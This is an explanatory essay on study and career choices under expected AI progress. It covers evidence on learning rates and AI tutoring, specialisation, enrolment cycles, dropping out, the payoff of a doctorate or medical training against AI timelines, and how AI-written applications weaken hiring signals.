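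A related question is whether some people are fast learners. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed more than a million answers from 27 datasets, most of them from online practice in mathematics, science and languages. After the lectures and reading, students answered about 65% of questions correctly on average, but their scores varied widely. Each extra attempt at practice then improved accuracy by a very similar amount from student to student. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that students still end in different places.

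Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found much the same in a large and varied sample of students. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells educational software for practice, so the finding suits the company's business. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general chemistry students, had similar results. A student a quarter of the way up the class started at 54% and one three quarters of the way up started at 69%, but their learning curves were nearly parallel.

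A head start still saves a lot of time. If every student gains 2.5 percentage points per attempt, the chemistry student who starts at 54% needs 11 attempts to reach 80%, and the one who starts at 69% needs five. An observer would call the second student a fast learner, though she only knew more to begin with.

There are good reasons not to read too much into this. Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates differ more than the wording suggests. He adds that the measure starts after the lecture, so someone who learned most of the material from the lecture can have the same measured rate as someone who learned very little from it. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* measured how quickly 36 people worked through an online Python course. The fastest moved two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. The faster learners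 also scored higher on the tests afterwards, so they weren't just rushing.

People probably do differ in how quickly they learn from scratch, but nobody has a reliable way to raise that speed in general. Some people can therefore probably learn fast enough to move into whatever becomes scarce, but a student can't plan on becoming one of them. She can acquire the knowledge that many later subjects assume. If she reads difficult material well, writes clearly and knows some statistics, she can start an economics or epidemiology course closer to 69% than to 54%. This is near transfer, and it works because the new subject uses the old skill.

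Study methods also help. The practice systems in Koedinger's data showed students immediately whether an answer was right. Someone learning alone from a book gets no such feedback unless they arrange it, and many people reread the chapter instead because that feels easier.

### What AI tutors have done so far

AI could supply the feedback and explanations that used to require a teacher. If AI greatly speeds up learning, people will lose less by specialising now and retraining later, and also by putting off specialising.

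*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested this with 211 students at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or similar tools. Everyone then took a test without AI and came back a week later for a second test and another essay.

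Students without access to AI averaged 56.3% on the first test, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), which was only borderline significant. Some students broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain on that test.

How students used AI seems to have mattered a lot. Those who mostly asked it to explain things kept their advantage on the second test. Those who had it do the work handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better in the first session, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than anyone else's. Fewer than ten students used AI to do the work, and they chose to do so, so the comparison is weak by itself. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments in which researchers randomly assigned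 people to be steered towards using AI as a tutor. In four of them, scores were higher afterwards, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations.

The other two were less encouraging. A tutor built to give students extra support taught them about as much as ordinary ChatGPT. Written advice on using AI led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Across 14 other studies of AI and learning, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, so the Middlebury results are fairly typical.

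AI can also harm learning. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) on Chinese secondary students, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same. At Middlebury, students with AI studied for about as long as those without it. People teaching themselves can stop as soon as the exercises are done, so they may do better if they decide in advance how long to study.

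The Middlebury results also give a rough idea of how much time AI might save. Students without AI gained about 1.02 standard deviations from the study session, and AI increased that gain by a little over a quarter. If the same held for a whole subject, which is optimistic, a twelve-month course would take between nine and ten months. That would be a useful saving, but it wouldn't let anyone become a specialist within a few months to enter a field that is hiring now. Students tend to expect more. Those who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their second score by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

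### The case for real expertise

People who favour specialising often point to the need to check what AI produces. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a historian who looks for errors in research produced by AI, since AI still makes strange mistakes and people want an expert to catch them. A generalist may find a flawed report convincing because it is well written.

Experts may also learn more from AI than beginners do. In an experiment described by Contractor and Reyes, patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Afterwards, the senior lawyers did better work without it, but the junior lawyers did not. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whom they also cite, found that programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar library did much worse when later tested without it. Perhaps a senior lawyer notices why the AI's draft is better than her own, while a junior one just accepts it. If this pattern is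 typical, beginners need to build expertise before they can learn much by relying on AI.

But expert checking is worth less as AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 tax opinions and 20 contain a serious error. An expert who catches 80% of the errors finds 16, and a generalist who catches 20% finds four, so the expert prevents 12 more. If the AI improves until only two drafts in 1,000 contain a serious error, the expert prevents about one more than the generalist. Employers will keep paying for the same amount of expert checking only if they need ten times as many opinions or each error does far more damage. In some fields software can also do the checking, as it now does for formal proofs in mathematics.

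Expertise is therefore safest where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can test the answer automatically. Examples include deciding whether a patient is well enough to go home and judging whether a safety test measured what it was supposed to measure. Even in this work, a newcomer has to become better than the AI at noticing something, which gets harder every year.

Another argument is that mastering one field teaches a person how to master another. Someone who has done it knows how much work it takes, how experts disagree and how it feels to understand something badly without realising it. This seems right to many people who have mastered a field, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the research on transfer gives reason for caution. A chess master who takes up law knows that she will need years of practice, but she still has to do that practice.

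The graduates who changed fields offer some indirect support. English students had specialised at 18, yet those who left their subject caught up within six years, so deep study had evidently not trapped them. It may have taught them something useful, or they may have been capable people who would have recovered from any degree.

Narrow expertise can also be quick to acquire. The adviser quoted earlier observed that a year has often been enough for new questions in AI policy. A student with a short planning horizon may do better to pick a small, new problem than to spend that year on introductory courses in five subjects. The question may go away, but she would then have lost one year rather than eight.

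### Three profiles for one student

A first-year student likes biology and might want to work on preventing pandemics. She could spread her time evenly over biology, economics, programming, history and philosophy. She could put almost all of it into one laboratory technique. Or she could spend most of it on infectious disease and the rest on statistics, writing and using AI well.

The figures below are invented. They show how useful she would be to an employer, on a scale where a full specialist in a healthy field scores 100.

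| Profile | Her field keeps its value | Her field loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 65 | 65 |
| Narrow | 100 | 40 |
| One depth plus breadth | 90 | 60 |

If q is the chance that the field keeps its value, the narrow profile averages 40 + 60q and the mixed one averages 60 + 30q. The mixed profile has the highest average for any q between about 17% and 67%. She would prefer the broad profile only if she were very pessimistic about infectious disease, and the narrow one only if she were fairly confident in the technique.

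The answer depends at least as much on how much people lose by switching fields. If they lose as little as the graduates of 1980 did, the narrow profile might still be worth 80 after its field declines and the mixed one 85. The narrow profile is then the better choice whenever q is above about a third. The ability to retrain quickly, usually treated as a reason to stay general, therefore also makes specialising safer.

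The broad profile is less safe than it looks in the table, which leaves out the possibility that AI will devalue all five subjects together. Economics, programming, history and philosophy all involve reading and writing on a computer, and AI may improve at all of them in the same year. Adding something with different weaknesses, such as clinical or laboratory work, would protect her more than adding a fifth subject of the same kind.

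For her livelihood, the mixed profile is the most sensible default, since she has only one career and can't spread the risk across several. Her broader skills should be ones she will use in her main field anyway. Statistics, for example, is useful to an epidemiologist and remains useful to one who leaves the field, which isn't true of most second subjects.

If she mainly wants to contribute, she can specialise more narrowly. A team working on pandemic detection can get its breadth by hiring people with different skills, so it may have little use for another generalist but badly need someone who understands how a particular virus spreads. Other people are betting on other specialisms, so the field as a whole doesn't depend on her having guessed right. Her own income still depends on that guess, so savings or a skill she can sell elsewhere would make the narrower choice easier to live with.

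## Choosing a field of study and how long to study

Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, surveyed 3,801 American college students in October 2025. Of these, 16% said they had changed their major or field because of AI's potential impact (Gallup, *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*), and 47% had thought at least a fair amount about doing so (Axios, *AI is making college students change majors*, 2026). Men were more likely than women to have considered changing (60% against 38%) and to have changed (21% against 12%).

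The students came from an opt-in online panel, so they may not be typical. People who change major also usually have several reasons, and Gallup didn't ask which way they had moved. Some were probably moving towards AI, since 14% of bachelor's students said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling.

### Which subjects are shrinking

Enrolment records show a clear move away from computing. Computing enrolment at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). The centre's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) put the drop this autumn at 12.4%, while health subjects grew by 6.2%. The autumn figures will probably change in January, because only about 46% of institutions had submitted their data, according to Palmer and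 Knott's *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (2026).

The economist Jacob Light, whose research appears in The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*, lists five possible causes of the fall and can't separate them: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, poorer preparation in maths, demographic shifts linked to immigration, and the rise of data science. AI is therefore an obvious possible cause, but not an established one.

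Students do not seem to be avoiding AI-exposed subjects in general. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the think tank Economic Innovation Group, scored each degree by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates took before generative AI. Enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering more than made up for the fall in computing.

However, 2017 was five years before ChatGPT, so much of that growth may have come before students had any reason to worry about AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the more exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant. The data stop before this autumn's larger drop in computing. So far students seem to be leaving software in particular, and many are choosing other subjects that lead to office work.

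### How shortages turn into gluts

A student who joins many others in switching from computing to another field may have to compete with them for jobs when she graduates. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman described this problem in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). An appendix to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains it step by step.

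If employers suddenly want more engineers, as they did when the United States set up NASA in 1958, colleges need about four years to train them. Until then, employers can only compete for existing engineers, so pay jumps and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts many students, who all graduate at about the same time, and pay drops below the level at which it will eventually settle. People then talk of a glut, enrolment falls, and four years later there are too few engineers again. On a graph of supply and demand, the path of pay and employment looks like a cobweb.

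A little algebra shows how large the swings are. Suppose that each extra $1,000 of pay draws e more people into the profession and makes employers want d fewer. If pay is now x above its long-run level, then when the next wave of students graduates it will be

−(e / d) × x

above that level, which means below it if x is positive. Take e = 600, d = 1,000 and pay that is $20,000 too high. The students it attracts will graduate into pay that is $12,000 too low, and those who enrol during that slump will graduate into pay that is $7,200 too high. The swings die out if e is smaller than d and grow if it is larger.

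The model assumes that students look at today's pay and expect it to last. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, repeated Freeman's analysis, extended it to 1986, and found that the model closely followed the ups and downs of engineering enrolment. But Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand also fits the data reasonably well. If students see a glut coming, fewer of them enrol and the glut is smaller. Immigration also dampens the cycle, because employers can hire engineers from abroad within a year.

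Today's students seem to follow pay. *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark* (Wilkie-Rogers, 2026) uses online career profiles to compare graduates of the same colleges. In 2016, new computer science graduates earned about $19,000 more than mechanical engineers, but by 2024 the difference was less than $10,000. Subjects whose pay advantage grew between 2020 and 2024 generally attracted a larger share of students. Mechanical and industrial engineering, which had stayed at around 3% of students for years, make up nearly 7% of the class that will graduate in 2029. By then, mechanical engineering may no longer pay as well as it did when those students chose it.

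The last collapse in computing enrolment shows the risk of abandoning a field too quickly. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2001, students turned away from computer science. The industry was hiring at its old rate again by 2004, but enrolment didn't recover substantially until after 2007, according to Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*. Many people believed that software jobs would soon move overseas or be automated. Someone who started a computing degree in 2002 despite these predictions and graduated in 2006 would have entered an excellent job market.

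The fear of automation has much better evidence behind it this time. In the cobweb model, demand changes once and then stays constant while the supply of graduates catches up, but AI could keep reducing demand throughout a student's degree. If a graduating class is 12% smaller but employers have 30% fewer openings for it, there are about 20% fewer openings per graduate. A smaller class therefore makes computing somewhat less risky than the headlines suggest, but it doesn't make computing an unusually good choice.

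The lag is longer for doctorates. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the number of new doctoral students in computing fell 12.8%, but doctorates awarded rose 14.4% because the large intakes of the early 2020s were finishing. People looking for research jobs now face more competition than usual, though those who start a doctorate now should face less when they finish.

Before switching subjects, a student should find out how many people are already enrolled in the new one and what its graduates earn today. She should be most suspicious of a subject that has just become popular for the same reason she likes it. Enrollment in health subjects, for example, has grown for three years in a row. Demand for care is growing too, but a nursing student can't assume that hospitals near her will hire all the extra graduates in 2030.

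A student who likes psychology may not have to switch majors to learn the basics of AI. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an eight-week summer programme at Colby College in Maine, in which 30 students from 23 majors learned those basics and then built projects together. They didn't need programming experience. A computer science student would find it harder to learn psychology this way, because eight weeks is too short to learn much of it.

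### Finishing, speeding up, pausing or leaving

In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore quotes an argument for leaving college from Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had helped run the university's AI safety club. Jurković said that if AI is going to automate a student's career by the end of the decade, each year at college is "one year subtracted from your short career". In August 2025, he thought the full automation of the economy was perhaps five or six years away.

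How much working time a student gains by leaving college early depends on how quickly she finds useful work and how much of it she could have done while enrolled. Suppose she has six years available and two years of college left. If she leaves today and starts useful work at once, she gets six years of it, compared with four if she stays. If she needs a year to find a job without a degree, she gets five. If she stays but does useful work half-time during her last two years, she also gets five, and she finishes her degree.

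Students in AI safety circles who talk about dropping out may be asked what they would do instead. A full-time job in the field or a place on a research programme is a good answer. Studying alone and applying for jobs is a much weaker one, because a student can do both while enrolled and has no gap to explain if the applications fail. Landymore's article is mainly about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AI would kill everyone before she graduated. Whether or not her fear was exaggerated, she had something to do instead, and she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety.

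Todd gives similar advice in the 2025 80,000 Hours article on AI and jobs. He thought the case for dropping out had become stronger, especially at universities that don't let students use AI, but he usually warned against it unless the student already had an offer of paid work. The student could try to get such an offer sooner through summer projects, or finish her degree faster. Requiring pay is stricter than asking "to do what?", since a volunteer project would be an acceptable answer to that question. It is also a better rule for anyone without savings. Unlike a plan to learn machine learning at home, an employer's offer is some evidence that a stranger thinks her work is useful.

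Visa rules can determine whether international students should stay in college. An American student visa normally depends on being enrolled, so leaving college may mean leaving the country. A job offer alone doesn't solve this, because the main visa for skilled workers generally requires a degree. For a foreign student who wants to work in Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area, finishing the degree may be the fastest route, even if some required courses are dull.

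How much of the degree is left also matters. Suppose each year of study costs $40,000, including lost wages, and a finished degree adds $15,000 a year to earnings, while an unfinished one adds nothing. A student with four years left would need almost 11 years of higher earnings to recover the remaining $160,000, while a student with one year left would recover the remaining $40,000 in under three. Neither can recover what they have already spent. Two students who expect transformative AI at the same time could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions, with the first-year leaving for a good job and the final-year student turning the same job down or asking to start after graduating.

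Students rarely choose between studying hard and leaving altogether. *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, written by a student after one year at a university in Atlanta, puts the student's engagement with classes at about 65% of the maximum in the first semester, 40% in the second and a planned 15% in the third, as AI safety work took over. The right comparison for this student is between leaving and a degree done at 15%. Staying at that level takes up little time, but it is also less valuable because the student learns less. A commenter suggested switching to an easier major that needed about 15 hours a week, and called the degree a good insurance policy in case AI takes longer than the student expects.

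An easy major makes sense if the student spends the freed hours on something better and won't later need what she avoided. A student who drops a hard statistics course to do more AI safety research may find that the research requires statistics. She could instead drop hard courses unrelated to anything she plans to do, and keep the hard ones she will use within a few years.

Taking a temporary break is often a better way to test leaving university than dropping out permanently. In a reply to *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, someone who had left university because of AI advised others not to, and suggested considering a temporary break first. A commenter in *Dropping out* said that students can take one to four semesters off and that their university will very probably take them back. Another commenter was glad to have left after the first year to work at a startup, but realised after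 about two years that they needed more formal training. These are only a few people's experiences. Students who want a break should get the terms of their return in writing and check what happens to scholarships, loans and visas.

Patrick Collison left MIT twice and now runs the payments company Stripe. Fortune (2026) reports that he told young founders in July that there is no harm in finishing college if they enjoy it. He had a very good reason to leave, but he said his own urgency had been a bit unnecessary. His case is unusual, and when he was a student few people expected AI to do most jobs within a few years.

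A student who wants to leave college because of AI may have another, more important reason. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of enrolled adults said that in the past six months they had considered stopping or withdrawing, most often citing stress and mental health, followed closely by cost. An exhausted student may find a forecast of superintelligence in 2028 more persuasive than she otherwise would. A term off, a lighter timetable or a cheaper college might help her more than a career in AI safety.

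### Whether timelines matter for a doctorate

A doctorate raises the same questions over a longer period. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) set out a view then common among career advisers. Alex Lawsen, who advised people at 80,000 Hours, used a public forecast with a median date for AGI of July 2027. It gave a 41% chance that AGI would come more than about six years later, and a 9% chance that it had in effect already arrived. If work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay is worth it if it makes the person a little over twice as effective. How well someone suits a particular doctorate can easily make a bigger difference than that, so Lawsen thought people should spend more time thinking about fit.

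He also objected to treating a doctorate as six years of school, because much of it is closer to a junior research job and some students produce important work in their second year. A doctorate replaces the first six years of a career rather than delaying all of it, since someone who went straight into a job would also have been learning the basics in those years. For careers that don't require a doctorate, though, he thought people should first check whether they could start without one.

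Tristan Cook agreed with much of this but said that it didn't support the title. Cook argued that if most forecasts had become shorter in the past few years, fewer people should probably be doing doctorates, and each should have to be a better fit than before. Advice not to worry about timelines could leave too many people in graduate school.

Cook was right about the logic. If AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, a six-year delay pays only if it multiplies a person's effectiveness by more than

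1 / (1 − h)^6

At 5% a year the multiplier is about 1.4, and at 10% it is 1.9. Lawsen's advice is sound for those two forecasts, because fit could easily matter more than the difference between them. But at 20% the multiplier is 3.8, and at 30% it is 8.5. Very few doctorates make anyone eight times as effective. Timelines therefore matter much more to the decision when they are short.

Todd also replied to Lawsen, objecting that the calculation values every year of work before AGI equally. He argued that building up the AI safety community early was worth more because it was growing by more than 40% a year, and would perhaps still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. He guessed that an extra year of work now might be worth 3 to 10 times as much as an extra year a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to between 2.6 and 6.2 times over a decade, so the top of his range requires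 some of the faster early growth. Like Ord, he thought that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years.

Lawsen answered that other omitted considerations supported the opposite conclusion. People working just before AGI will see it more clearly, as Ord had also argued, and experienced researchers become more useful as a field fills with juniors who need direction. It is also easier to leave a doctorate than to get into one, though he admitted that this doesn't help if a student's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, since it is then too late to leave.

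In 2025, 80,000 Hours urged caution about long training but had no objection to one or two years. It said graduate study could still make sense for students who expect slower AI progress, think true expertise might become more valuable, might do useful work along the way, or have no better option.

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, goes much further. In *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, Fore (2026) quotes him as saying that by the time someone finishes a doctorate in AI, "AI itself is going to be gone" as a subject. He recommends a narrower topic such as AI for biology, or perhaps no degree at all. Tarifi himself earned a doctorate in AI in 2012 and now runs an AI company. If he is right about the timing, his advice to study AI for biology has much the same problem, since an AI that had completed AI research could presumably do much of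 the work in biology too.

Fore also spoke to Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago. One of Hoffmann's doctoral students, who had no professional experience, had just left for a job paying a "high six-figure" salary. Hoffmann saw no reason to make students continue when they could already get the job they wanted. This suggests that, under short timelines, a student could treat a doctorate as a paid position from which to look for something better. How well this works depends on whether companies in the field hire students before they finish or insist on the degree.

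### Counting the work done during study

For someone who mainly wants to contribute, whether a doctorate is worthwhile depends a lot on what she produces as a student. Suppose she could start work now and produce one unit a year for 40 years, or do a five-year doctorate first. Suppose also that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and that work done after it arrives counts for nothing. The table shows how many units a year she must produce after the doctorate to make it worthwhile.

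| Chance of AI arriving each year | No useful work during the doctorate | Half a unit a year during it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 1.71 | 1.36 |
| 20% | 3.05 | 2.03 |

If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a student who does nothing useful during her doctorate has to triple her later output to make up for the time, while one who works at half the normal rate only has to double it. So the choice of supervisor and topic may matter more than the choice between a doctorate and a job. A student whose supervisor lets her study how to detect deception in current AI models could publish something useful in her second year. One who has to spend three years on courses and another person's project is closer to the student who does nothing useful. Before accepting a place, an applicant can ask the supervisor's current students what they had finished by the end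 of their second year.

Skipping the doctorate has drawbacks that aren't in the table. A commenter on Lawsen's post had avoided a doctorate partly because industry paid more. As an independent researcher, the commenter then found it harder to learn rigour and to publish, and worried about having less credibility, but still thought that learning only the skills the work needed was worth these drawbacks.

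### When a doctorate pays for itself

The effect on a student's livelihood is a separate calculation, in money. As an invented example, suppose a doctorate takes five years and costs her $45,000 a year in lost pay, after counting her stipend. It then raises her pay by $30,000 a year for the remaining 35 years of a 40-year career. The total cost is $225,000, which takes seven and a half years of higher pay to recover. Without AI, the doctorate therefore breaks even 12.5 years after it starts, and by the end of her career she is $825,000 ahead.

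Now suppose that each year there is a chance h that AI ends both incomes for good, the one she would have had without the doctorate as well as the one she has with it. Write s for 1 − h, the chance of getting through a year without this happening. Weighting each year's loss or gain by the chance that AI hasn't yet arrived, the doctorate breaks even when

45,000 × (1 − s^5) = 30,000 × (s^5 − s^40)

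The solution is s ≈ 0.905, so the doctorate loses money on average if h is above about 9.5%. At that rate, there is an even chance that AI arrives within about seven years. The doctorate still breaks even on average, although it takes 12.5 years to pay back, for two reasons. If AI arrives early, it would also have ended the job she gave up, so she never bears the full cost of the doctorate. She may also collect the higher pay for decades if AI arrives late.

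The third column below gives her average gain or loss when AI ends both incomes. The last column assumes instead that after AI arrives, people with the doctorate still earn $15,000 a year more than people without it, half the original premium. If AI arrives while she is still studying, she finishes the degree without losing any more pay.

| Chance each year | Even odds that AI arrives within | Both incomes end | Half the premium survives |
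|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | +$825,000 | +$825,000 |
| 2% | 34 years | +$462,000 | +$650,000 |
| 5% | 13.5 years | +$174,000 | +$515,000 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | −$10,000 | +$437,000 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | −$82,000 | +$424,000 |

If the doctorate keeps even half its value, it pays off on every forecast in the table. At 20% a year, it would break even if only about 8% of the premium, or $2,400 a year, survived. For a student deciding whether a doctorate will pay off, its value after AI arrives therefore matters at least as much as the arrival date.

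But the last column is too generous, because it counts a dollar in 2060 as worth as much as a dollar today. With an interest rate of 5% and a 20% yearly chance of AI, about 23% of the premium has to survive for the doctorate to break even. If none of the premium survives and the interest rate is 3%, the doctorate loses money once the yearly chance of AI exceeds about 6.8%. That is equivalent to even odds of AI within about ten years, compared with seven when interest is ignored. It is hard to see why anyone would pay extra for a doctorate in a subject in which AI does all the research. The premium is more likely to last if the doctorate qualifies her for work that a person must do by law, or that people strongly prefer a person to do.

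AI might also remove the doctorate's pay premium without affecting ordinary jobs. If the student notices and leaves at once, the threshold is still 9.5%, because she stops losing pay as soon as the extra earnings disappear. If she insists on finishing, it drops to about 7.7%. Shortening the doctorate from five years to four helps more. It then pays as long as the yearly chance is below about 11.9%, which is equivalent to even odds within five and a half years.

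The formula uses the chance that employers stop paying people in her occupation, not the chance that AI research is automated. She might use 20% a year if she is a programmer and 5% if she is a clinical psychologist.

### Medicine

Fore reports that Tarifi also thinks people training as doctors may be wasting years, partly because medical schools teach so much outdated material and require so much memorisation. American doctors spend four years in medical school and at least three more as residents, who treat patients under supervision, so medicine looks worse than a doctorate on length alone.

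Medicine pays so much more, though, that judging it by the length of training alone can be misleading. Suppose medical school costs $100,000 a year in fees and lost wages, residents earn about what they would have earned elsewhere, and qualified doctors then earn $150,000 a year more than they otherwise would for 33 years. By the same method as before, and still without interest, medicine breaks even if the chance of AI arriving is about 15% a year. At that rate, there is about a two-in-three chance that AI arrives before she finishes her residency.

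Few people should train as doctors on those odds. The average depends on a minority of cases in which AI arrives late and the student earns a great deal. In most cases, the training costs her several hundred thousand dollars and earns her little or nothing. If AI cuts her earnings while she still owes her loans, she is worse off than the formula suggests. New federal caps on graduate student loans, which Palmer and Knott report took effect this academic year, may also make it harder to borrow the whole amount. But a student who thinks the yearly chance is nearer 5% has little financial reason to give up medicine because of AI.

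Medicine is also more likely than most doctorates to keep its value after AI arrives, because the law reserves some work for licensed doctors and the profession has some control over how many people get a licence. *Korea's STEM Talent Challenge*, a report from the technology think tank ITIF, describes how quotas on medical places in South Korea protect doctors' earnings, while engineers have no such protection. It calls it rational for top students there to choose medicine. Quotas also prevent the cobweb, since high pay can't increase the number of students. But they depend on politics, and a government that can offer voters cheap AI diagnosis has a strong reason to change the rules.

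Medical residents do useful work for several years before they finish training, which helps a student who wants to contribute as well as earn. The four years of medical school before residency are harder to justify if transformative AI may arrive soon. If she wants to care for patients and expects AI to transform medicine by 2032, nursing would let her start sooner and cost less. If she already has a place at medical school and can afford it, she could start and reconsider after the first year, when she would have spent a quarter of the money.

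## Proving ability through projects, work samples and credentials

Students who cut their training short still have to persuade an employer that they can do the work. AI has made this harder, because people who can't do the work can now send in an application that looks just as good.

Employers know little about the people they hire. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that employers on Freelancer.com, a website for small remote jobs, get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Employers can't try out 60 people for a small job, so they rely on signals, which are things they can observe that tend to go with ability.

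### When a signal is informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that employers can learn about ability from a signal only if sending it takes able people less money, time or effort than it takes others. Otherwise, able people have no more reason to send it than anyone else. A project that took 300 hours is therefore a poor signal of skill if anybody willing to put in 300 hours could have done it.

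Suppose that everyone would gain V from an employer thinking them able. Each unit of polish in an application costs an able applicant a and a less able one b, and the employer interviews only people whose applications have at least q units. Able people apply and the others don't bother if

V / b < q < V / a

If a job is worth V to each applicant, and each unit of polish costs an able applicant a and a less able one b, the able applicant has to spend at least (a / b) × V to stand out. If V is $20,000, a is $1,000 and b is $2,000, that is $10,000 worth of effort, for ten units of polish. If AI cuts a to $400 and b to $500, each unit is cheaper, but the employer has to ask for 40 units to keep the less able out, so the able applicant spends $16,000. If AI made the two costs equal, no amount of polish would distinguish the able applicant from the less able one.

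Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, gets the same result from a fuller model, in which able applicants can lose more from being easier to imitate than they save by using AI. They do best to rely first on evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, and to add polished documents only if they can't get enough of that evidence. Vaccari assumes that polished work has no use except as a signal of ability, which is about right for a cover letter but too pessimistic for a project that teaches the applicant something.

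A student can therefore ask how much harder a signal would be for someone who can't do the job, if both of them used AI. Rough answers for some common signals are:

| Signal | How hard is it to imitate with AI? |
|---|---|
| Tailored cover letter | Easy |
| Unsupervised take-home task | Easy if AI can do the task |
| Long list of projects | Easy, and getting easier |
| Answering questions about one's own work | Hard in person, less hard online |
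| Supervised work trial | Hard |
| Reference from someone who used the work | Hard, unless the referee is a friend |

### What happened to cover letters

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade how well each written proposal fitted the job, and used click records to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent only a minute and a half on average, but those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250.

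By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less time to write.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated how the market before ChatGPT would have worked without written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers were barely worse off, because they also paid lower wages. If real employers are in a similar position, they may not rush to fix their hiring, and able newcomers will have to find their own ways to stand out.

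Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave some paying members the AI tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52%. It weakened by about 36% even for letters written without the tool, so applicants who wrote their own letters lost out too. Employers paid more attention to past jobs and reviews instead, and the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply strengthened by 22%, which favours people who already have a record. But total hiring and wages didn't noticeably change in the five months after the launch, so the market had not become as bad as the simulated one.

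Applicants may not benefit from using AI to improve their letters. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so these applicants did not get more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

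AI can make ability harder or easier to recognise, depending on whether it helps beginners or experts more. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Overall, access to AI raised evaluators' errors in judging expertise by 4–9%, because it helped non-experts slightly more than experts. But among people from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged expertise more accurately. A student therefore has good reason to look for projects in which AI helps a skilled person much more than a beginner.

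### How well work samples predict performance

An employer who no longer trusts letters can use a work sample test, which asks applicants to do some of the work. Psychologists judge such tests by the correlation between people's scores and their later performance in the job, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* compares estimates from a well-known 1998 review with a revision by Sackett and colleagues. The estimate for work sample tests fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and the estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

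The older figures were too high because earlier reviews misapplied a statistical correction, as *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* explains. Researchers adjust the correlations upwards because employers see only how the people they hired perform, and those people differ less from one another than applicants do. Structured interviews may now be the best predictor of job performance, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* from SIOP, a professional society of workplace psychologists.

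Even the best methods are far from reliable. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who picks the higher scorer of two random applicants gets the better worker about 61% of the time with work samples (a correlation of 0.33) and 64% with structured interviews (0.42), compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The correlations for structured interviews also vary more between studies. One standard deviation below average, the two methods are almost equal, at about 0.23 for interviews and 0.24 for work samples.

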